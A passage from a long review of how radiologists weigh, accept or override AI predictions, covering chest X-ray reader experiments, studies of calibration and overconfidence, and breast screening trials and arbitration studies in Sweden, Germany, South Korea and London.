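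If each row is weighted by its share, correctly combining the AI's and radiologists' assessments would have cut the average error by nearly 8 points. A radiologist who only underweighted the AI would still have gained about 5 points, but one who also ignored the overlap would have gained almost nothing, which matches the actual result. Ignoring the overlap therefore seems to have reduced the gain more than underweighting did. Part of the 8-point gain would have come from correcting the radiologists' own overestimates rather than from the AI's information, since their probabilities averaged 23% for findings that the panel considered present in about 15% of cases.

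Radiologists raised their probabilities when the AI was uncertain, but lowered them and became more accurate when it was confident that a finding was absent. Agarwal and colleagues considered another explanation for the increases, that radiologists reported whichever probability was higher, the AI's or their own, for instance because legal liability made them reluctant to rule anything out. That explanation can't be right, because reporting the higher probability would never have lowered their estimates.

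The possibility that the radiologists believed the AI's inflated predictions is harder to dismiss. A radiologist who starts at 20%, sees a prediction of 40% and moves up to 24% may be reasoning quite well from a misleading number. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood what the predictions meant. The difference matters because a hospital could correct inflated predictions far more easily than retrain its radiologists.

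The analysis also assumes that once we know a radiologist's reported probabilities and whether the finding is present, nothing else in the radiologist's reading is related to the AI's prediction. This assumption is difficult to check and could easily be false. Two radiologists might both report 10%, one because of a scar and the other because the image is blurred, and the same AI prediction should then affect their estimates differently. The program that estimates the correct combination can't distinguish them, except through the probabilities they gave for other findings. The experiment's finding that uncertain predictions made radiologists less accurate doesn't depend on this assumption, but the explanation for it does.

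Agarwal and colleagues registered their main comparisons in advance, but not this modelling. Researchers who choose a model after seeing the data can unintentionally choose one that suits their expectations. However, the independent version also fit best when they used all the findings, and when they used a different statistical method.

The evidence that radiologists gave the AI only a quarter of the weight it deserved is weaker than the evidence that they ignored the overlap between its information and their own. In one check, the researchers replaced each radiologist's unaided probability with an estimate of how often the panel found the abnormality when radiologists reported that probability. The weights were then nearly equal, at 0.60 for the AI's evidence and 0.64 for the radiologist's own. All three versions of the model fitted worse than before, but the one that treated the two sources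 as independent was still clearly the best.

### Readers who know how often they are right

The check made such a difference because the formula treats a radiologist's stated probability as an accurate summary of what they know. An overconfident radiologist might say 5% for findings that turn out to be present 20% of the time. The AI's evidence would then need a likelihood ratio of 19 to bring that radiologist to even odds, when a ratio of 4 ought to be enough. That radiologist would override many correct readings even if they gave the AI's evidence its full weight.

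In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (2024; published in a journal in 2026), Caplin, Deming and colleagues studied overconfidence using a task that anyone can do. They asked 732 people recruited online to look at 160 photographs of faces and give the probability that each person was over 21. About two-thirds of the participants saw an AI's probability for half of the photographs. The researchers told them that the AI was better than the average person but not as good as the best, and that its probabilities were accurate. No participants learned the correct answers during the task.

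The AI was more accurate than about 94% of the people who worked without it. Its help raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from about 65% to 72%, but 68% of the people who worked with it would have done better by copying its answers.

Caplin and colleagues measured calibration as the gap between a person's average confidence and their accuracy. Without the AI, almost 80% of participants were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded average accuracy by 10.6 points. Among equally accurate people, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about 1.4 points more from the AI. People who had low accuracy and knew it gained the most, nearly 10 points.

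More confident participants lost more accuracy on photographs where the AI was right, while less confident ones lost more where it was wrong. This would be expected if more confident people override the AI more readily.

Martin, who also worked on the photograph study, looked for the same pattern among the 227 radiologists. Among radiologists of equal accuracy, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained an extra 0.49 percentage points in yes-or-no accuracy, nearly as much as the average gain from the AI. The estimate is imprecise, though, with a margin of error that runs from under 0.1 points to about 0.9.

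Calibration also helps to explain why earlier analyses did not clearly show weaker radiologists benefiting most. Weaker readers have more to gain from an accurate AI, but if they also tend to misjudge their own accuracy, as the weaker participants in the photograph study did, they will miss some of that gain. When Martin allowed for calibration, the extra gain associated with one standard deviation of lower accuracy doubled, from 0.34 to 0.69 points.

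The radiologists' result is fragile. It was strongest, at 0.81 points, among the 35 radiologists who always saw the AI on their second look at a patient. Among the 33 who read each patient four times, it was 0.15 points, which could be chance. It was also weaker when the radiologists had the patient's clinical history, as they usually would in practice (0.26 points, against 0.64 without it). A more detailed measure of calibration, which compares confidence with accuracy at each of ten confidence levels, gave an association of 0.36 points, which could also be chance.

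The result also does not isolate the effect of overconfidence, because the main measure penalises too little confidence as much as too much. When Martin used a measure that separates the two, there was weak evidence that radiologists gained 0.34 points less for each additional standard deviation of overconfidence.

Even a firm association wouldn't show that improving a radiologist's calibration would make the AI more useful to them. Well-calibrated radiologists may also be more careful, or more used to thinking in probabilities, and either could help them use an AI. The same caveat applies to Caplin and colleagues' estimate that perfect calibration would let the AI shrink the gap between stronger and weaker participants by 61% instead of 34%, because they assigned the AI at random but could not do the same with calibration.

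*Are You Really Sure?* (2024) comes closer to a test, though not with radiologists. One group of participants received help in matching their confidence to their accuracy. When they disagreed with the AI, they went with whichever of the two was more confident more often than a group without that help did. They also ended up more accurate than the AI alone, which the other group did not. But the first group was already right 78% of the time before seeing any advice, compared with 75% for the AI, so the help may have improved their own judgment as much as their use of the AI's. And because this AI was slightly less accurate than its users, the result is weak evidence about an AI that outperforms most of its users.

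### Outputs without reasons

These explanations all concern the clinician's reasoning, but the AI's output may also be at fault. If radiologists can't tell which part of the image raised the AI's score, they can't tell whether the AI responded to the scar they have already considered or to something they missed. This makes it very hard to allow for the overlap between the two readings.

For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina observed 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital over ten months and recorded more than 1,000 diagnoses. The departments used AI to look for lung nodules on CT scans, mark suspicious areas on mammograms, and estimate children's bone age from hand X-rays. The tools' results came without explanations. In each department, the radiologists formed their own opinion before looking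 at the AI's result, and the two differed in most cases.

The lung radiologists examined the AI's marks and regularly changed their diagnoses as a result. One looked into three unexpected marks, rejected one and added the other two to the report. The breast radiologists usually glanced at the marked area and dismissed the mark. One said of the AI's results, "It's not worth my time to evaluate it."

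Since all three tools were equally opaque, opacity can't by itself explain why radiologists used one and dismissed another. Lebovitz and colleagues emphasise the work the lung radiologists put into checking the marks. The breast radiologists had more than 100 patients a day and less than three minutes for each, which left little time for checking, although the lung radiologists were under pressure too.

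The two tasks also differ in what a mark can contribute. A lung radiologist worries most about overlooking a nodule among hundreds of similar white spots. A mark points to one of these spots, and the radiologist can scroll through the neighbouring slices to see whether it continues, as a blood vessel would, or stops, as a nodule would. In the breast, the harder question is whether a visible abnormality is malignant, and a mark without reasons doesn't help to answer it. Karssemeijer's group had drawn much the same distinction, between search errors and interpretation errors, in the days of CAD. If this is right, explanations would matter most when the radiologist has already seen the abnormality and disagrees with the AI about what it means.

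However, clinicians may not accept what the AI has marked even when they can see it. Most of the physicians in Hwang and colleagues' study left a faint cancer unreported although the AI had marked it.

### Answers that never arrive

Lebovitz and colleagues could not tell whether the breast radiologists were right to dismiss the marks, because nobody had full information on what later happened to the patients. In one case, a radiologist asked a woman to return for more images of an area that the AI had not marked. A week later, a colleague looked at the new images and judged the area harmless. The AI had apparently been right not to mark it, but only years of follow-up could have confirmed that.

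The radiologists, too, have little chance to learn when to trust the AI if they seldom find out whether an override was right. The examples they studied before the chest X-ray experiment would have shown them what typical predictions looked like, but not when to doubt one.

Feedback seems to have helped the physicians in Groh and colleagues' study, who relied more on the better version of the AI. But the South African physicians had also practised with feedback and still rejected many of the algorithm's correct readings.

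One reason may be that overlap is much harder to learn about than overall accuracy. In the scar example, the radiologist would have to notice that 7% of patients like this one have the disease, rather than 14%. To tell those rates apart with any confidence, they would need to see about a hundred patients with the same kind of shadow and the same middling score, and find out whether each had the disease. Few radiologists will see that many confirmed cases of even one such combination. A computer with access to thousands of past readings could learn these rates more easily.

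### What the radiologist knows and the AI does not

Clinicians often defend overrides by saying they have information the AI lacks, and in many cases they are right. The breast radiologists dismissed some marks because they could see the same spot, unchanged, on an earlier mammogram. In the chest X-ray experiment, at every level of AI prediction, unaided radiologists gave higher probabilities to patients who had the finding than to those who did not. Their readings therefore contained information that the AI's predictions did not.

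Extra information gives radiologists a reason to disagree with the AI more often, but not to discount its evidence. If the patient's history makes pneumonia very unlikely, the radiologist's own odds are already low, and the AI's evidence should still multiply them by the same amount, provided the history doesn't change what the image means. A radiologist whose own odds are 0.02 and who sees a prediction with a ratio of 8 should end at odds of 0.16, a 14% chance, so overriding the AI is correct under the formula.

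If radiologists discounted the AI's predictions because they had information the AI lacked, they should have discounted them more when they had the clinical history. In the experiment, seeing the predictions moved radiologists' probabilities 4.0 points closer to the AI's when they had only the X-ray and 3.8 points closer when they also had the history, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The histories were sometimes a single word, so this result may understate how much radiologists discount the AI when they know a patient's case well. But it suggests that most of the discount had little to do with what they knew about the patient.

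## Screening trials: what became of mammograms that the AI flagged, 2021 to 2025

The chest X-ray experiment used old cases, so overrides affected no patients. In 2021, researchers in Sweden, Germany and South Korea began testing AI in working breast screening programmes, where a radiologist who dismissed an AI flag could be sending home a woman with cancer. All three studies found more cancers with AI than without it. Radiologists in the studies also dismissed thousands of AI flags, and how many of those flags were correct is still largely unknown.

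### Three independent readers in Stockholm

The ScreenTrustCAD trial at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm tested an AI from Lunit, which partly funded the trial. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports on 55,581 women who attended between April 2021 and June 2022. Two radiologists and the AI each read every mammogram without seeing the others' answers. If any of them flagged it, the case went to arbitration, where two radiologists decided whether to recall the woman. These arbiters could see the AI's score and its outline of the suspicious area, and knew the earlier readers' decisions.

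All three readers assessed every woman's mammograms, so the researchers could work out which cases each combination of readers would have sent to arbitration and what happened to those cases.

| First readers | Sent to arbitration | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| The AI | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
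| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

If the AI had replaced the second radiologist, the programme would have found 11 more cancers and recalled 73 fewer women. More cases would have gone to arbitration, but the arbiters dismissed a larger share of them. The lower recall rate therefore depended on radiologists overriding the AI and usually being right.

The third row, which looks even better, reflects the arbiters' decisions as well as the AI's. It shows nearly as many cancers as two radiologists found and about half the recalls, but the arbiters dismissed 2,301 of the AI's 3,162 flags. Recalling every woman the AI flagged would have meant recalling 5.7% of those screened, almost twice the 2.9% recalled under ordinary double reading. At least one radiologist had also flagged 227 of the 246 cancers. If the AI were the only first reader, the arbiters would lack that second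 flag and might dismiss some of those cancers.

The hospital replaced one of its two first readers with the AI in June 2023. Nicholls reports in *One AI, one radiologist* that the recall rate has since fallen by 26% and cancer detection has risen by 12.2%. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the hospital could have contributed, but both changes were in the same direction as in the trial.

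### Flags from the AI and flags from colleagues

The arbiters treated flags differently depending on their source. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (2025), Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues grouped the cases this way. Their analysis covers 54,991 women and 235 cancers, slightly fewer than the main analysis. The last column of the table gives the number of cancers divided by the number of flags.

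| Flagged by | Flags | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 recalls | Cancers per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| The AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22 | 1.0 |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| The AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25 | 9.7 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34 | 28 |

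Women flagged by one radiologist alone were three times as likely to be recalled as women flagged by the AI alone. But among the women recalled, cancer was more than six times as common in those flagged by the AI alone.

That second comparison makes the AI's flags look better than they were. The arbiters recalled only 1 in 22 of the women flagged by the AI alone, presumably those whose mammograms looked most suspicious to them. A group selected so strictly will contain a high proportion of cancers even if most of the flags are poor. If the arbiters had recalled the AI's group at the same rate as the radiologist's, they would have recalled 267 women instead of 86. If none of the additional women had cancer, the PPV would have dropped from 22% to 7%.

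Counting cancers per flag removes this selection effect. Cancer was found in 19 of the 1,886 cases flagged only by the AI and 9 of the 1,858 flagged only by radiologists, so the AI's flags led to a cancer finding about twice as often. This difference is uncertain because there were so few cancers. If the two kinds of flag were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in eleven.

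The evidence is much firmer for mammograms that two readers flagged. When the AI and one radiologist flagged a mammogram, the arbiters found cancer in 61 of 632 cases, compared with 9 of 629 when two radiologists flagged it and the AI did not. This almost sevenfold difference is far too large to be due to chance, yet the arbiters recalled a smaller share of the first group. They seem to have given a colleague's opinion more weight than the AI's when they should have done the opposite.

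Cancers per flag is also an imperfect measure, because it includes only cancers in women whom the arbiters recalled. The arbiters dismissed 388 cases flagged by the AI and one radiologist, and 269 flagged by two radiologists. If anything, the AI's group probably has more uncounted cancers, which would make the true difference larger.

The arbiters may have made these choices because they mistrusted the AI. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* quotes the researchers' alternative explanation, that the AI may respond to signs that are less obvious to a radiologist. In their earlier paper, the researchers had also suggested that arbiters were inclined to dismiss a case when they knew two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious in it.

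An arbiter can reasonably consider two colleagues' opinions, but all three opinions rest on the same image, so adding them together may count much the same evidence three times. The AI's outline gave arbiters a specific place to check, and in all 19 cancers that only the AI had flagged, it matched the location of the tumour.

The arbiters also overrode the AI by recalling 623 women it had not flagged, 18 of whom had cancer. Recalling none of these women would have cut recalls by nearly half but missed the 18 cancers, about 8% of the total. There were about 34 false recalls for each cancer found this way, so the overrides were worthwhile only if one considers a missed cancer at least 34 times as bad as a false recall.

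### Alerts that the radiologist must answer

In the German study PRAIM, Eisemann and colleagues analysed 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. For 260,739 of the women, at least one of the two radiologists reading the mammogram used software made by Vara, some of whose staff were on the research team. A radiologist who passed a mammogram that the software had flagged had to respond to the alert immediately, whereas in Stockholm the arbiters considered the AI's flags later, without the radiologist who had overlooked the cancer.

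The AI classified 3,959 of these women's mammograms as highly suspicious. It displayed the alert for 2,233 that the radiologist had judged normal. Radiologists accepted slightly less than half the alerts.

| | Examinations | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist accepted the AI's alert | 1,077 | 541 | 204 |
| Radiologist rejected the AI's alert | 1,156 | not reported | not reported |
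| AI tagged as normal, but sent to arbitration | 8,032 | 1,905 | 20 |

The accepted alerts led to about one in eight of all the cancers found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that the programme would otherwise have missed all 204 of these cancers, although the second reader might have flagged some of them without the alert. When a radiologist who had passed a mammogram accepted an alert, the case still went to arbitration, and about half of these cases went no further.

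Radiologists appear to have considered the alerts before rejecting them. They spent a median of 99 seconds on examinations that the AI rated highly suspicious, compared with 30 seconds on those it did not rate. Part of that difference must be because any suspicious mammogram takes longer to read.

Overriding "normal" tags took about 400 arbitrations and 95 recalls for each of the 20 cancers in the bottom row, while accepting alerts took fewer than three recalls per cancer. But without the overrides, the women with these 20 cancers would have received a negative result.

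Eisemann and colleagues modelled what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms that the AI classed as normal, which were 57% of the total. They compared each outcome with that of women screened without AI.

| | AI-supported reading, as it happened | AI-normal mammograms left unread (modelled) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | +17.6% | +16.7% |
| Women recalled | −2.5% | −15.0% |
| Cases sent to arbitration | +1.4% | −19.4% |

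On these figures, reading the AI-normal mammograms detected very few additional cancers and caused most of the avoidable recalls. The model assumes that radiologists would have read the remaining mammograms exactly as before. But cancer would have been more than twice as common among those, and radiologists who expect more cancer may recall more women. The model also excludes women whose cancer both the AI and the radiologists missed. They would have received the same result either way, but nobody knows how many there were.

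### How secure the German gain is

The gain of 17.6%, or one extra cancer per 1,000 women, has a margin of error of about 6% to 31%. It also depends heavily on a statistical adjustment, because the women were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use Vara's software, and they could see the "normal" tags in the worklist before choosing. Some read the normal-tagged mammograms in the AI software and then switched to their usual program, which had better tools for examining suspicious images.

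As a result, suspicious mammograms were more common in the group without AI. Before adjustment, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without, a gain of about 8%. To correct for the imbalance, the researchers gave most weight to mammograms that were about equally likely to be read with or without the software, given who read them and whether the AI had tagged them as normal. That raised the estimated gain to 17.6%.

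The direction of the correction makes sense because the group without AI started with an advantage. When the researchers applied the same method to a made-up intervention that could have had no effect, they found a difference of only 0.8%. However, they had to replace their original analysis plan during the study, and more than half of the estimated gain comes from the adjustment. The evidence that AI raised detection is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact figure.

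The one extra cancer per 1,000 women included about 0.6 cases of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which the abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk duct. Some DCIS would never become dangerous, so finding it can lead to unnecessary surgery. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. Of the 204 cancers found through accepted alerts, 142 were invasive and 61 were DCIS.

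It is hard to say whether radiologists were wrong to reject an alert, because a biopsy might have shown that the AI was correct without leaving the woman any better off. Eisemann and colleagues say they cannot yet tell whether the 1,156 rejections spared women needless tests or missed chances to find more cancers early.

### Aided radiologists and AI alone in South Korea

Unlike the two European studies, the South Korean study compared radiologists aided by AI with an AI that makes the decision itself. In South Korea, a single radiologist reads each mammogram. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer screening in mammography (AI-STREAM)* (Chang, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) followed 24,543 women screened at six university hospitals in 2021 and 2022. Breast specialists with more than ten years of experience recorded a decision, saw the AI's scores and marks, and then made the final decision.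 Radiologists who did not specialise in breast imaging later read the same mammograms in a simulation that had no effect on the women's care.

| | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| Breast specialists, unaided | 1,100 | 123 |
| Breast specialists, aided | 1,113 | 140 |
| General radiologists, unaided | 1,548 | 95 |
| General radiologists, aided | 1,690 | 120 |
| AI alone | 1,535 | 128 |

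The specialists found 17 more cancers with the AI's help, with only 13 more recalls. They also found 12 more cancers than the AI alone, with 422 fewer recalls, though chance could explain the difference in cancers. Raising the AI's cut-off could not have matched the specialists' results, because it would have reduced recalls without detecting any more cancers.

The general radiologists improved even more, but they still made more recalls than the AI alone and found slightly fewer cancers. They must have dismissed at least eight cancers that the AI had flagged. Their overrides were therefore harmful on balance, although specialists given the same AI output on the same mammograms made useful ones.

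The specialists could compare the new mammograms with earlier ones, which this AI could not do. Like the breast radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed, they could dismiss a spot that had not changed. Chang and colleagues suggest that this advantage helps explain the AI's additional false alarms.

The study's design also favoured the specialists. Only their final decision sent a woman for further tests, so the table left out any cancer that the AI or the general radiologists had flagged but the aided specialists had dismissed. The table also could not show the specialists finding fewer cancers with AI than without it, because if a specialist had dropped a correct recall after seeing the AI's reading, that cancer would have been missing from both rows.

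A second analysis corrects part of this problem by including cancers diagnosed within a year of the last woman's enrolment. Yee's *AI-CAD could improve breast cancer detection* reports that this analysis covers 148 cancers, eight more than the specialists had found. The AI had flagged five of those eight but missed 12 cancers that the specialists found.

| | Specialists recalled | Specialists did not recall |
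|---|---|---|
| AI flagged | 128 cancers | 5 cancers |
| AI did not flag | 12 cancers | 3 cancers |

The AI flagged 1,535 mammograms and the specialists recalled 1,113 women, so the specialists dismissed at least 422 of its flags. Five of the dismissed flags were cancers, or at most about 1.2%. On the evidence so far, the specialists were right to dismiss nearly all of these flags, and overriding the AI led them to find 12 additional cancers and miss five. But South Korea screens women every two years, and more of the women whose flags were dismissed may have developed cancer in the second year.

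### Counting the cancers among dismissed flags

The arbiters in Stockholm decided not to recall 1,800 women whom only the AI had flagged. If the Korean figure of 1% also held there, 18 of these women would have had cancer, almost as many as the 19 whose cancers the arbiters did find among women flagged only by the AI. Recalling all 1,800 to find them would have meant 1,782 false recalls, more than the total number of recalls in the analysis. The arbiters might therefore have dismissed many correct flags and still been right to dismiss most of the flags. A better way of choosing among the flags would have been more useful than accepting more of them.

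Only follow-up can establish the true number. The Stockholm trial's protocol, Capio S:t Göran Hospital's *Artificial Intelligence in a Population-based Breast Cancer Screening* (2022), called for a search of cancer registries for diagnoses up to 23 months after each screening. That period ended for the last participants in May 2024. AuntMinnie reported in March 2025 that the researchers still described the interval cancer analysis as future work, and the results do not appear to have been published since. Follow-up of the rejected German alerts also seems to be unpublished. Chang and colleagues expect their final results after 2026.

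The Stockholm follow-up can show which readers had flagged the women who later developed cancer, and whether the arbiters had dismissed more cancers flagged by the AI than by their colleagues. It cannot compare the interval cancer rates of different combinations of readers, because every woman had the same three.

A cancer that appears later does not by itself prove that the AI's flag was right. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. In 82 cases, they could find no sign of cancer even in hindsight. Some of those tumours may have been too small to see or may not yet have existed. To count correct flags fairly, researchers would therefore have to check whether the AI had marked the place where the cancer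 appeared, as the Stockholm researchers did for the 19 cancers that only the AI had flagged.

Many dismissed flags will turn out to be false alarms. The Norwegian study *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* covers 129,385 examinations, with 947 cancers found at screening or in the interval afterwards. The 5% of examinations with the highest AI scores would be about 6,500. Even if all 947 cancers were among them, about 85% would be from women with no cancer diagnosed before the next screening. Some women with high scores remained free of cancer through two further screening rounds.

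Other flags will turn out to be correct. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a British study with 39 months of follow-up, Google's AI flagged a quarter of the interval cancers. The AI analysed old mammograms, so no arbiter could accept or dismiss those flags.

A randomised trial can show whether a screening programme misses fewer cancers with AI. In Sweden's MASAI trial, HealthDay (2026) reports, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, which established only that AI was no worse. A programme can improve even when its radiologists dismiss some correct AI flags. For example, if an AI correctly flagged 30 cancers that two radiologists would have missed, and the arbiters recalled 20 of those women, the programme would find 20 more cancers than before, but the arbiters would have dismissed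 the other 10.

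## Arbitration studies with long follow-up: cancers lost and false alarms avoided, 2026

Researchers who use old mammograms don't have to wait years for follow-up, as they would in a live trial. The records of a woman screened in 2016 already show whether she had cancer by 2019, and radiologists can arbitrate her case today without knowing the outcome. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used this approach for 50,000 women from two London screening centres, with a Google AI as the second reader. Some of the researchers work for Google.

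A companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested the same AI alone. It covered 115,973 women at five British screening services and compared the AI with the first person to read each mammogram.

| | First reader | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 43.7% | 54.1% |
| Specificity | 95.2% | 94.3% |
| Women flagged, per 1,000 | 55 | 65 |
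| Cancers flagged, per 1,000 women | 7.5 | 9.3 |

Both sensitivities look low because the researchers counted every cancer found within 39 months. British women attend screening every three years, so this period includes interval cancers and cancers found at the next screening round. No reader could have caught them all, since most interval cancers do not show on the previous mammogram, according to PHE Screening's *New duty of candour toolkit published to support breast services* (2017), a notice from the national screening programme.

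Per 1,000 women, the AI flagged 1.8 more cancers than the first reader and raised eight or nine more false alarms, or about five for each extra cancer. That is a very good ratio by screening standards. In a simulation with the AI as second reader, the number of cancers flagged by at least one reader rose by 18 to 20%. The simulation could not show how many of those flags arbiters would accept.

### Arbitration with the AI as second reader

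Warren and colleagues put that question to 22 accredited readers, 18 radiologists and 4 specialist radiographers. They excluded mammograms that the AI could not process, such as those showing implants, which left 45,602 women. They constructed two versions of each woman's screening, one using the two original readers' opinions and the other using the first reader's opinion and the AI's.

The 22 readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated every case that its centre's rules would have sent to them. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, and the other every case that either reader wanted to recall. This produced 8,732 arbitrations, 5,283 of them in the AI version. The arbiters looked at the current mammogram and any earlier one, then saw the first reader's notes and the AI's boxes around suspicious areas. They had practised on 100 cases that showed both the AI's answer and the true one, but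 only one arbiter had used AI before.

Of the 45,602 women, 723 had cancer by the end of the follow-up. The table shows how many of them either reader flagged before arbitration and how many the final decision would have recalled. The figures for healthy women are approximate.

| | Two human readers: flagged | Recalled | Human and AI: flagged | Recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at that screening (352) | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
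| Interval cancers (136) | 21 (15.4%) | 8 (5.9%) | 44 (32.4%) | 12 (8.8%) |
| Next-round cancers (235) | 30 (12.8%) | 13 (5.5%) | 80 (34.0%) | 19 (8.1%) |
| All cancers (723) | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |
| Healthy women | 3,900 | 1,600 | 5,300 | 1,400 |

Before arbitration, the version with AI had flagged 70 more cancers than the version without it. After arbitration, the difference was nine, which could easily be due to chance. Nearly all of the additional cancers had been interval and next-round cancers, and the arbiters dismissed most of those.

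Warren and colleagues conclude that reading with AI was no worse than reading by two humans, within a margin of five percentage points. They estimate that it would take 36 to 44% less of the readers' time, even with more arbitration. But it would not have led to noticeably earlier diagnoses, although the AI's results on its own had suggested that it would.

### Twenty-five false alarms for each cancer

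The arbiters overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer and on 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women it had flagged. The next table compares the two kinds of override. Its figure for the number of cancers the AI flagged is calculated from published percentages.

| | Flagged by the AI | Dismissed by the arbiters | Share dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at that screening | about 332 | 13 | 4% |
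| Interval and next-round cancers | about 105 | 80 | 76% |
| No cancer | 3,124 | 2,307 | 74% |

The arbiters were very good at telling false alarms from the cancers in the first row, though by definition those cancers had already convinced the original radiologists. They dismissed the cancers in the second row, which came to light one to three years later, about as often as they dismissed false alarms. Those cancers evidently looked to them much like healthy tissue that the AI had marked.

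Even so, 2,307 of the 2,400 dismissals spared a healthy woman a recall, or about 25 women for each cancer dismissed. This is the strongest evidence so far that overriding an AI can do a lot of good. If the arbiters had accepted all the AI's flags, the programme would have recalled about 9% of women instead of 3.9%.

With 25 false alarms avoided for each cancer missed, the arbiters were too strict if missing a cancer is more than 25 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. However, dismissing a flag did not always mean losing a chance of early diagnosis, for reasons that are not reflected in the count of 93.

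With AI as one of the readers, arbitration led to more missed cancers but fewer false alarms. Without arbitration, a flag from either reader would have led to recall, so one woman in eight would have been recalled, and only 8% of those recalled would have had cancer. Arbitration raised that share to 20% and the specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%, but lowered the sensitivity from 65.4% to 49.2%. This brought the programme close to the balance between missed cancers and false alarms that two human readers and their arbiters already had.

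A higher AI threshold could have prevented some of the false alarms that arbitration avoided. The companion study suggests that an AI set to match human specificity would raise fewer false alarms and still find a competitive number of cancers. The arbiters could not take the AI's confidence into account because the display showed no scores, so a box that had barely passed the threshold looked the same as one far above it.

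### The right woman and the wrong place

Warren and colleagues counted an AI flag as correct if the woman had cancer within 39 months, regardless of where the AI had placed its boxes. They then checked the boxes against the site of the cancer, which they knew for 84 of the 93 women.

| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and other places | 20 |
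| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Only places without cancer | 36 |

*Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026), Google's own summary of the research, says the arbiters "mistakenly overruled" the AI on all 93. That is too harsh on the arbiters in the cases of the 36 women in the last row. An arbiter who examined the marked spot and found nothing malignant there judged it correctly, and the AI flagged the right woman partly by luck. The AI flagged 7% of healthy women, so it would have flagged about 26 of the 371 women with interval or next-round cancers even if it could not detect early cancers at all.

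The arbiters avoided nearly 50 false alarms for each cancer they dismissed, counting only the 48 women with at least one correctly marked cancer.

Warren and colleagues suggest that the AI's false boxes also distracted the arbiters from the correct ones. The 93 women had an average of 1.27 false boxes each, compared with 0.52 among all women with cancer. Healthy women whom the AI flagged must have had about 1.7 each, since the average over all healthy women was 0.12 and only 7% had any. The 93 therefore looked more like the AI's usual false alarms than like its usual cancers, and an arbiter who had learned to distrust cluttered images would have dismissed many of them.

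### What the earlier mammograms showed

Of the 93 women, 75% had an earlier mammogram for comparison, versus about half of all the cases arbitrated in the AI version. The arbiters said the earlier images had changed their decision for about two-thirds of the women who had them, or roughly 46 of the 93. The AI did not use earlier images. In a survey after the study, 12 of 21 arbiters said the AI was unreliable in cases with earlier images.

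Comparing an image with earlier ones is usually sound, because a scar or a harmless calcification tends to stay the same while a cancer tends to grow. The companion study shows how much human readers depend on this comparison. Among women attending for the first time, who have no earlier images, first readers wanted to recall 11.8% and the AI only 7.1%, although the AI flagged slightly more cancers. Among women who had attended before, the AI flagged more women than the human readers did.

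Comparing an image with earlier ones fails when a cancer changes too slowly to notice. An arbiter who sees the same faint calcifications as three years ago will reasonably judge them harmless, and will sometimes be wrong. An AI that made this comparison itself might raise fewer false alarms, and arbiters would lose their best reason for dismissing its flags.

### Whether a recall would have found the cancer

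The mammograms in the London study were years old, so no woman went back for tests because of an arbiter's decision. A recall counts as a success in the study if the woman had cancer, but a real recall helps only if the tests find the cancer.

Mammograms taken years before a cancer was detected may often have contained little for radiologists to find. *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026) examined 61 Norwegian women whose mammograms had received high AI scores both two and four years before screening found their cancer. Four years before detection, each of two AI systems had marked the right place in about 60% of the women it had scored highly. Two radiologists who reviewed the correctly marked mammograms, knowing where the cancer would appear, still judged 83 to 89% of them to be negative or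 to show only vague signs that did not justify a recall.

Results from studies of interval cancers are more mixed. *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* covers 120 interval cancers whose earlier mammograms had received the highest AI score. The AI had marked the right place in 93. Reviewers saw nothing there in 37 of these and only vague signs in another 31, which leaves 25 that a radiologist might plausibly have recalled. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026) examined 46 interval cancers after tomosynthesis, which images the breast in thin layers. The AI had located 16 of them, and 10 of those were reasonably visible to the reviewers.

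The share of correctly marked cancers that experts could see ranged from about one in nine to almost two in three. The samples are small and the researchers selected them differently, so applying any of these figures to the 48 correctly marked cancers in London would be unwise. Some of those were probably missed opportunities, and some were cancers for which no radiologist could have justified a recall.

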